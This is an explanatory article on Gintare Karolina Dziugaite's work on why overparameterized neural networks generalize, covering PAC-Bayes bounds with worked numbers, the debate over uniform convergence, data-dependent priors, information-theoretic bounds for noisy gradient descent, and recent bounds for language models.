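# Gintare Karolina Dziugaite's research on why deep neural networks generalize

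## Why large neural networks posed a problem for learning theory

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the theory of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets using examples. Many networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that such a flexible model will overfit, meaning that it will fit the chance details of its examples and fail on new data. In practice, these networks often predict new data well. Since 2017, Dziugaite has tried to explain why, mostly with the statistician Daniel M. Roy of the University of Toronto, and to prove numerical guarantees that support the explanation.

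Dziugaite read mathematics at Warwick and Cambridge and took her doctorate at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani. Her thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), brings together three papers with Roy and one with Roy and Ghahramani. She wrote in it that the core ideas came out of discussions with them, and that she did all the theory and experiments except for one set of results that she and Roy derived jointly. According to her profile at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, she led the Trustworthy AI program at Element AI, which later became part of ServiceNow, before she joined Google in Toronto. She is also an adjunct professor at McGill University. Her other research concerns networks with most of their weights removed and, more recently, ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

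### Risk, training error and bounds

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which a shopper at the Groningen market wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Suppose the shopper tastes 1,000 mangoes and settles on a rule that misjudges 20 of them. The rule's training error is 2%. Its risk is the probability that it misjudges a new mango from the same source. If the risk is 5%, the generalization gap, which is risk minus training error, is 3 percentage points. Practitioners can't compute the risk exactly without access to the whole source, so they estimate it with the test error, the error rate on examples kept out of training.

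The usual way to find a rule with a neural network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch. If a batch contains several mushy mangoes that the current rule wrongly classifies as good, the step makes softness count for less.

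A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the risk or the gap, typically with high probability over the draw of the training set. An upper limit of 12% on the shopper's risk would be useful, but a limit of 130% would be uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. A test set already gives a good estimate of the risk, so bounds are mainly useful for explanation. Dziugaite noted that SGD reliably gives low test error in some applications and rapidly overfits in others, and she wanted a theory that could predict which would happen.

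### Why worst-case bounds fail

For a single predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data, a bound is easy. Its training error is an average over m independent trials, and by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, that comes to 0.6 percentage points. But training picks the predictor after looking at the data, and it picks one that does well there, so the calculation no longer applies. The classical remedy is uniform convergence: prove that the gap is small for every predictor in the class at the same time, and it will be small for whichever one training returns. For a class of N predictors the ceiling rises to

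√( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The extra term, ln N, accounts for the number of settings the learning algorithm can choose from. A network with 1,649,402 weights, each a 32-bit number, has so many possible settings that ln N is about 37 million. With 50,000 examples, the ceiling is roughly 1,900%.

Counting does not work for infinite classes, so theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split some sets of three points in every way but no set of four, so their VC dimension is three. The number of parameters is not always a guide. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that sine curves with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing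 Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, concluded that an error bound based on VC dimension needs about as many examples as weights before it drops below 100%. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many. Each unit connects to all 784 pixels, so that layer alone has 56,448 weights, and practical networks are far larger.

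None of this contradicts the mathematics, because a VC bound has to hold for every possible source of data and every predictor in the class, including contrived ones that SGD would never return. A vacuous bound guarantees nothing, but the network may still generalize. One could therefore hope that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of the class, and that a bound for that part would be informative.

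### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that hope much harder to hold. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". They kept the architecture and training settings the same. Because the random labels had no relation to the pictures, a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

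A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, about what guessing among ten categories would give. Memorizing the random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the training data.

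The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same number of weights, the same training algorithm and the same training error, but the gap between training and test error was about 14 points in one and 90 in the other. Network size and low training error can't explain this difference because they are the same in both runs. Much of standard theory fails for the same reason. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a given sample, and for these networks it must be close to its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it is also the same for both runs.

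The idea of a small "effective" class also fails in its simple form. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if SGD could reach only a simple set of predictors, the gap between training error and risk would have to be small whatever the labels were. With random labels the risk is necessarily high, so the training error would have been high too, but it was zero.

Regularization, the general name for deliberate restraints on training, does not explain why large neural networks generalize. A common example is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Zhang and colleagues got 89.05% test accuracy from the small Inception network with weight decay and randomly cropped images, and 85.75% with neither. The restraints helped, but the network achieved most of its generalization without them.

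The experiment leaves open any explanation that depends on the labels or on the particular weights that training finds. Work going back to Peter Bartlett in 1998 bounds the risk by the size of the learned weights instead of their number, and many theorists thought it had explained, at least qualitatively, why large networks generalize. Zhang's results "instigated" an investigation by Dziugaite and Roy, who evaluated the most recent bounds of this type for networks trained by SGD and found them vacuous. They insisted that a theorem does not establish that a network generalizes if its upper bound on the risk is above 100%, however suggestive the quantities in it may be, but they did not conclude that no bound of this type could work.

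Their own approach, which gave the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks of this kind, replaces the size of the class with a comparison between two probability distributions over weights, one fixed beforehand and one found with the help of the data. The measure of comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p it is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

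The divergence between two fair coins is zero. The divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time is about 0.51, but with the coins in the opposite order it is about 0.37, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It grows as the two distributions assign increasingly different probabilities to the same outcomes.

### The challenge to uniform convergence

After 2016 many theorists kept using uniform convergence and looked for better descriptions of the predictors that SGD returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the problem was uniform convergence itself. The paper received an award for new directions at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

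Part of their case was empirical. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of various sizes, updating the weights after each example. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m to the power −0.43. Two leading weight-based bounds rose at a rate of at least m to the power 0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting point when there was more data to fit. With ten times the data, the error shrank by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. This is a bad sign for a theory of why more data helps, although the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

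The other part was a proof that can be followed with a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal, which always matches the label, and a very large number D of coordinates that contain only random noise. One pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so the resulting weights contain the signal and a copy of the noise from every training example. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, the signal contributes about +4 to the score of the correct label. On a training example, the stored copy of its own noise adds about +32. On a fresh example, the noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing when D is much larger than the number of training examples, m, so the score stays near +4 and the classifier is right. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the score of each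 example to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

Such a reversed training set will almost never occur by chance as the test set for that classifier. But because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set on its own is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all predictors. Each predictor has its own bad dataset, and there are too many to exclude them all. The bound therefore has to cover a case in which the risk is close to zero and the error on the dataset is 100%. This is true even if the class is limited to predictors that the algorithm actually returns and that all have tiny test error.

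Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjectured that SGD in general finds predictors that are simple on a large scale but have microscopic irregularities around the training points. Dropping the noise weights in the linear example gives a classifier with a good bound, but in their view this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. They suspected that bounds for altered networks, including Dziugaite and Roy's, might work by suppressing the irregularities in a similar way.

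### A surrogate predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the counterexamples and disputed the moral. Their proposal was to apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor Q close to the learned predictor h, and to account separately for the difference between the two. On average over training sets, the gap of h equals the sum of three terms:

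- the risk of h minus the risk of Q;
- the risk of Q minus the training error of Q;
- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

This is only addition and subtraction, and the skill is in choosing Q. A good surrogate fits the training data slightly worse than h does but belongs to a class for which uniform convergence holds, which makes the middle term small. The other two terms don't require a guarantee over a whole class, so the argument avoids the problem of the bad datasets.

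Negrea and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler variant of the example with reversed noise. Inputs are strings of, say, 40 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are outside the training set and are the exact bitwise opposite of a training string. With 1,000 training examples, it errs on at most 1,000 strings out of about a trillion. But it gets every example wrong when all the bits and labels in the training set are flipped, so ordinary uniform convergence gives an error bound near 100%.

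To build the surrogate, they forget the first k bits of each training string and average over the classifiers that the algorithm would have produced with those bits redrawn at random. This average has the same expected risk as the original classifier, so the first term is zero, and its training error is still negligible. But it no longer fails on the flipped dataset, because hardly any of the redrawn strings match. For 1,000 examples and 40 bits, their theorem bounds the expected gap at about 0.7% if one forgets 20 bits and about 890% if one forgets only 10. Forgetting all the information about the data doesn't help either, because the three-term sum then equals the gap it was supposed to bound.

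Their other example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the fitted line passes through every noisy data point. The surrogate is the same fit to the same data with the noise removed from the labels. The original paper claimed a new risk bound under slightly weaker conditions than earlier work by Bartlett and co-authors. After Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error, Negrea and colleagues adopted the earlier conditions, and their bound now essentially matches the earlier one. Their contribution here is a new interpretation of a known result, with uniform convergence as part of the explanation. Neither example is a deep network, and both surrogates are built using the true rule behind the labels, which is unknown for real photographs.

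## Computing a meaningful error guarantee with PAC-Bayes

Dziugaite and Roy's comparison of two distributions over weights comes from PAC-Bayes theory, whose name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayesian statistics. The prior, P, is fixed beforehand, while the posterior, Q, may depend on the training data in any way. A stochastic neural network draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

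David McAllester proved an early version of the main theorem in 1999. Dziugaite and Roy used a variant due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

Here ê(Q) is the average training error of the stochastic network, e(Q) is its risk, and kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities of heads. If the right-hand side is small, the risk must be close to the training error.

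The classical counting bound is nearly a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. If P is spread evenly over N predictors and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln N. But if Q is spread evenly over a tenth of the predictors, the divergence is only ln 10, however large N is. The divergence can therefore be small if a large share of the predictors do well on the data, because Q can be spread over all of them.

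The proof starts with a single predictor chosen in advance, for which the average of exp((m − 1)·kl) over training sets is at most about m. The same holds on average over predictors drawn from P, because P doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is at most m/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. The proof then switches from P to Q using the fact that, for any quantity f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. This inequality holds for all Q at once, so one can choose Q after seeing the data.

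### The 2017 procedure

Around 2001, Langford and Rich Caruana computed such a bound for networks with two hidden units. They tested how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose. This doesn't work for large networks, where a single weight often has almost no effect. Dziugaite and Roy found Q by running gradient descent on the bound itself. Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0–4 against digits 5–9, with 55,000 training images. The procedure had four steps:

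1. Draw random starting weights w₀ and train with SGD until the training error is close to zero. Call the result w.
2. Centre a Gaussian prior on w₀, with the same variance λ for every weight. Centre a Gaussian posterior on w, with a separate variance sᵢ for each weight.
3. Run another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on a smooth version of the bound, adjusting the centre of the posterior, its variances and λ.
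4. Estimate the stochastic network's training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights, allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, and solve for the largest risk that the theorem permits.

Choosing λ using the data would normally invalidate the bound, so Dziugaite and Roy restricted λ to a grid of values fixed in advance and added a small term to the bound to account for the choice.

For these Gaussians the divergence is a sum over the weights:

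KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ].

A weight adds nothing to the sum if it stays at its starting value with variance λ, but it does add to the sum if it moves away from that value or has to be set precisely. Step 3 therefore makes the posterior as wide as it can without raising the training error too much.

Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds by centring the prior on w₀ than by centring it on zero. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so each function corresponds to a huge number of weight settings. Random initialization favours some of these settings over others, and SGD is unlikely to undo that.

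### The numbers

The network with one hidden layer of 600 units has about 471,000 weights, and its final divergence was 5,144. With δ = 0.025, the term ln(m/δ) adds about 15, and dividing the sum by 54,999 gives a right-hand side of about 0.094. The stochastic network's training error was 0.028. The largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094 is 0.161, so the risk is guaranteed to be at most 16.1%. A simpler formula, 0.028 + √(0.094/2), gives a looser bound of 24.5%. Counting the possible settings of 471,000 32-bit weights would replace 5,144 with about 10 million.

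| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Test error after SGD | Test error of stochastic network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

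The bounds for all six networks trained on true labels ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and each holds with probability 96.5%. With two hidden layers, increasing the number of weights sevenfold raised the bound by only about five percentage points. Training on random labels raised the divergence 39-fold and made the bound vacuous.

### Flat minima

The calculation quantifies an older idea. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, connected good generalization with weights that need little precision. At a flat minimum, the weights can change quite a lot without raising the training error much, so a few digits per weight are enough to describe the solution. A sharp minimum requires more digits because even small changes to the weights raise the error substantially.

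Dziugaite and Roy hypothesized that SGD can reach a good solution only when the weight settings around it, filling a fairly large volume, are almost as good. The final posterior describes part of that volume. With true labels, the original SGD weights lay closer to the posterior's centre than any of 10,000 random draws did, so the optimization had not moved to an unrelated region. With random labels, the centre moved considerably. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD finds flat regions in general, and under what conditions.

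### Objections

The guarantee covers the stochastic network, whose test error is about twice that of the network SGD returned. It also covers the expected error of a network made by randomly perturbing the weights once and keeping the result, but it doesn't cover the unperturbed network. Langford and Caruana had already acknowledged this limitation in the title of their paper, "(Not) Bounding the True Error".

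The task was also easy. Guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced two-class problem, so only a bound well below 50% is interesting. The 16% bound is low enough, but it is still almost five times the stochastic network's test error. Dziugaite and Roy wrote that they could demonstrate "nontrivial generalization" without explaining its full magnitude.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, called the method "very creative" but thought it gave "little insight into favorable properties of networks". The complaint is fair, because the divergence adds up hundreds of thousands of numerically optimized terms, and a small total doesn't explain why the network has a flat region around it. Arora and colleagues looked for properties they could measure directly. They injected noise into one layer of a trained image classifier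 and found that the noise faded as it passed through later layers. They proved that a network with this kind of stability has a compressed version with far fewer parameters, and they bounded the risk of that version. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the original network either. It improved on earlier bounds by orders of magnitude but was still vacuous.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression to get meaningful error bounds by giving higher prior probability to networks with shorter descriptions. The divergence is then roughly the length of the compressed file in bits, times ln 2. They removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small image network, and reduced it to an effective 6.23 KiB. The divergence was therefore about 0.59 per image for the 60,000 MNIST images, and the resulting error bound was 46%. On ImageNet,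 they got the first nonvacuous error bound, 96.5%, for a network with 65% training accuracy, compared with the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among the 1,000 categories.

### Priors that use the data

The divergence is usually the largest term in these bounds. Keeping it small requires choosing a prior close to where training will end up, which is difficult without any data.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, allowed the prior to use the whole training set provided that no single example had much influence on it. The condition, ε-differential privacy, is that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. In return, the right-hand side of the theorem grows by

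ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / 2m ).

With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.006 if ε is 0.1 and about 0.5 if ε is 1. It is therefore small only under very strict privacy, which is hard to achieve when training neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy used SGD with added random noise and proved that a prior close to a private one is good enough, but they couldn't measure how close their own priors were. On MNIST, their error bound was 21% for a classifier with 12% test error and 65% for one that fit the training data more closely and had 6% test error.

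*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) studied a simpler method, which builds the prior from some of the training examples and evaluates the bound on the rest. The learning algorithm still trains on all the examples. Other researchers had already used this method as a practical trick, but the paper showed that it can be essential, even for someone who knows the data distribution perfectly.

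The argument uses a version of the theorem in which the divergence enters linearly. For n examples and a constant β between 0 and 1,

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

Among all priors that ignore the data, the one with the smallest expected bound is the average of the posteriors that the algorithm would produce over all possible training sets. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior, because computing it requires knowledge of the true source. Let K be the expected divergence that remains with this prior. (K is also the mutual information between the weights and the training data.)

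Now let the prior depend on m of the n examples. The best choice is the average posterior over training sets that contain those m examples, and it leaves a smaller expected divergence, K′. But only n − m examples are left to divide it by. For β = ½, the data-dependent prior gives an expected bound at least as tight as the oracle prior's exactly when

K/n − K′/(n − m) ≥ B + a small allowance for the lost examples.

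B is the expected training error on the remaining n − m examples minus the expected training error on all n, and it is zero if one picks the m examples at random. Suppose, for illustration, that the divergence K is 80 for 100 examples and that using 24 of them for the prior reduces it to 15. The divergence per example falls from 80/100 = 0.80 to 15/76 ≈ 0.20, so the reduction in K easily makes up for the smaller sample.

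Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a prior that depends on some of the training data can give a meaningful bound when even the oracle prior can't. They adapted Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from every training example. They trained it on 100 examples with a shrinking step size, so that example t has weight 1/t and the first 24 examples account for about 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise. The oracle prior is an average over all training sets, so it can't predict the noise from these particular examples, and its bound is provably vacuous. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples already includes most of that noise, and its bound is about 0.15.

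The early steps of SGD on real networks also have a large influence on the final weights. For the prior, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a second network on an initial portion of the data, with the same starting weights and order of examples as in the main run. They centred the posterior exactly on the weights SGD learned from all the data. This gave a bound of about 11% on MNIST, compared with the 46% of Zhou and colleagues. The bound became looser when they trained to a lower training error, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways the prior couldn't predict. The guarantee was still for a stochastic network.

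They also trained networks by minimizing the bound directly, as in 2017 but with the better prior. On CIFAR-10, the resulting stochastic network had an error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23, while ordinary SGD reached an error of about 0.16. This is an impressive improvement in tightness, but the error of these networks kept falling as the prior used more of the data, up to about 90%. At that point the bound resembles an ordinary test on the remaining 10%, which can guarantee that a network's error is low but doesn't explain why.

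### Language models

Large language models pose a new difficulty because the words in a document are not independent examples. Treating each document as one example solves this, but leaves models with hundreds of times more parameters than examples. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors obtained nonvacuous document-level bounds only by compressing models more than 100-fold, which badly damaged their performance. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) then counted each token (a word or word fragment that the model predicts) as a data point, so the bound could divide by a much larger number.

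In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the token-level bound and applied it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. In their worked example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Its expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats higher, or about 3.8 in total, equivalent to choosing among about 45. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The bound improves with scale when data and parameters grow together, because larger models have less variable losses and are less affected by coarser storage of their parameters. It applies only to redrawing each next token while keeping the preceding training text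 the same, so it doesn't cover new documents.

Another approach bases the bound on the number of features a model uses internally, rather than its number of weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits per token on Gemma-2B's loss, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The bound for GPT-2 Small is barely informative, since it is 14.84, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37.

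The tightest recent results are for fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on problems whose answers a program can check. Since the original model already exists, the bound only has to account for the change in its weights. They trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, taught a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. Text generation is random, so they treated the random numbers behind it as part of the input.

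On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. These guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. They also require the original model to be independent of the training problems. That is doubtful where the problems come from public datasets that Qwen's developers could have used.

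### Does SGD have to select good solutions?

The 2017 hypothesis was about the solutions that SGD finds. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) instead studied a network picked at random from all those that fit the training data. They proved that such a network generalizes if a much smaller network can explain the data. If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, much smaller than the large network's roughly 10 million weights.

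A small network can be placed inside a large one by switching off the spare units with strongly negative biases. Many of the weights attached to those units can then take any value, so a single good small network corresponds to a very large volume of good large ones. Networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere take up much less volume once there are enough examples. In PAC-Bayes terms, if the prior is uniform over all allowed weights and the posterior is uniform over those that fit the training data, the divergence between them is the logarithm of one over the fraction of allowed weights that fit, so a large volume of solutions makes the divergence small. Gon Buzaglo and co-authors had proved a similar result for weights restricted to a discrete set of values, and Dziugaite and Roy reformulated their technique in 2025. Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and to data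 with some wrong labels.

So good generalization doesn't require an optimizer biased toward simple solutions, at least when a small network can explain the data. SGD may still have such a bias, and it may matter in practice. The random selection rule is infeasible to run, and Madhow and Wang, who call it unrealistic, didn't show that SGD behaves like it. Their result also gives a rate but no numerical guarantee for any trained network. With a fixed fraction of wrong labels, the bound grows in proportion to the width of the large network, so it can easily become vacuous for wide networks.

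## Measuring what the trained weights reveal about the data

With the best prior that ignores the data, the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound is, on average, the mutual information between the learned weights W and the training set S. This quantity, written I(W; S), also gives a bound directly. Daniel Russo and James Zou, and later Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky, proved that for losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples,

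expected gap ≤ √( I(W; S) / 2n ).

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of the pair (W, S) and the distribution it would have if the weights came from a separate training set. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the weights contain 100 nats of information about 50,000 examples, the gap is at most 3.2 percentage points on average over training sets.

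The proof uses the same change of distribution as PAC-Bayes. If the weights came from a separate training set, the gap on S would average zero, and the logarithm of the average of exp(λ·gap) would be at most λ²/8n for any positive λ. For weights trained on S, λ times the expected gap can exceed that bound by at most I, so it is at most I + λ²/8n. Setting λ to √(8nI) gives the result.

I(W; S) is hard to compute because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. But the expected divergence KL(Q‖P) is an upper bound on I(W; S) for every prior P that does not depend on the data, so researchers can use any such prior they can write down. I(W; S) can also be infinite, for instance when a deterministic algorithm processes continuous data. Adding noise during training avoids this.

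### Forecasting each training step

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, studied Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient + √(2η/β) · noise.

Here η is the learning rate, and a larger β means less noise. Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh showed in 2018 how to bound the information one step at a time. The final weights can't contain more information than the path that led to them, and the information in the path is a sum over steps. But their bound for each step used the steepest slope the loss could have anywhere, which for a deep network is very large or infinite. Other researchers used the squared length of the actual gradients, which is also very large during training.

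Negrea and colleagues left out one training example at random and built a prior from the other n − 1. At each step, the prior predicts the next weights by using the average gradient of the known examples in place of the missing example's gradient. The predicted and actual steps are both Gaussian with variance 2η/β, and their means differ by ηξ, where ξ is the error in the predicted gradient. The divergence for that step is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, or βη‖ξ‖²/4. The bound is the square root of half the sum of these terms over all steps.

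The error ξ is called the gradient incoherence. If all the examples pull the weights in the same direction, the gradient may be large, but it is easy to predict and adds little to the bound. When training uses small batches, the forecast is exact whenever the missing example isn't in the batch, which is 499 steps out of 500 for batches of 100 from 50,000 examples.

In experiments on several image datasets, the squared incoherence was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient length. The bound improved accordingly, but it still grew as training went on. More noise tightened the bound but made it hard to reach a very low training error.

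### Pairing each example with an unused one

In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a measure of information that can't become infinite. They draw 2n examples in n pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member to train on. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much the weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all 2n examples. It is at most n ln 2, and memorizing one example adds at most the information in one coin toss, however detailed the example is. The expected gap is at most √(2·CMI/n).

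Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* that CMI is never larger than the ordinary mutual information. The constant in the CMI bound is twice as large, so the bound isn't always smaller. But for some algorithms that learn a cut-off point on a number line, CMI is small while the ordinary mutual information is large.

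They also connected CMI with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training set. An attacker who knows the weights and all the pairs can identify the entire training set with probability at most (CMI + ln 2)/(n ln 2). For 1,000 pairs and a CMI of 100 nats, this limit is about 15%. It applies only to getting all 1,000 right, so the attacker could still be confident about some of them.

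For Langevin dynamics, Haghifam and colleagues built a prior that uses n − 1 of the training examples and a pair of candidates for the remaining one. It starts with even odds on which candidate is in the training set. After each step, a statistical test compares the actual change in the weights with the change each candidate would have produced, and the odds shift toward the better match. The prior then predicts the next step by averaging the two candidates' gradients, weighted by these odds. Each step adds to the bound in proportion to the squared difference between the two gradients, multiplied by the squared error of the odds. Very different gradients therefore add more to the bound at first, but they also make the right candidate easier to identify. Once the odds strongly favor the right candidate, further training adds almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, the bound levelled off after about 600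 steps.

The table compares the results at the end of training with the 2019 bound and a bound by Li, Luo and Qiao that uses gradient lengths. The last column uses the best rule found for turning the evidence into odds. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing, and a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image.

| Data and network | Training error | True gap | Li, Luo and Qiao | 2019 bound | 2020 bound | 2020 bound, optimized |
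|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.3% | 0.88% | 600% | 67.9% | 44.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.6% | 0.55% | 245% | 21.0% | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.0% | 3.7% | 599% | 82.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.4% | 32.9% | 20,754% | 4,113% | 71.8% | 63.0% |

The 2020 bounds are all nonvacuous, but they are loose. The best bound for the convolutional network on MNIST is 24 times the true gap. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is only about two, mainly because the network overfits badly. Adding the training error to the CIFAR-10 bound limits the risk to about 72%, while the actual error is about 42% and guessing would give 90%. The bounds also apply only to training with added noise. Gergely Neu, Dziugaite, Haghifam and Roy obtained a bound for ordinary SGD in 2021 by comparing it with a noisy version of itself, but the bound's rate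 was worse than the best known.

### Where the information bounds fail

In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022), Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, including Dziugaite and Roy, examined whether better proofs could close this kind of shortfall. They worked in stochastic convex optimization, a simpler setting in which theorists already know how well gradient descent performs. The loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so it has no poor local minima. Its slope is at most L, and the weights stay within a ball of radius R. With suitable settings, gradient descent's generalization gap and excess risk (its risk minus the lowest possible risk) are both of order LR/√n. Neither depends on the number of weights.

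Haghifam and colleagues proved that the gap in this setting is at most LR√(8·CMI/n), then constructed problems in which gradient descent generalizes well but this bound never shrinks. In one of them, each example has 2n² coordinates, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The loss is minus the inner product of the weights and the example, and L and R are both 1.

With n = 100, there are 20,000 coordinates. Gradient descent assigns a weight of about 0.1 to each coordinate that appears in the training set and zero to the others. The loss is therefore about −0.1 on a training example and zero on nearly every new one, so the gap is about 0.1, or 1/√n in general. But the nonzero weights identify the training examples. There is about a 37% chance that no two of the 200 candidates share a coordinate, and in that case the weights show which member of each pair gradient descent used. The CMI is therefore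 at least about 0.37·n·ln 2, and the bound stays above 1.4 however large n is.

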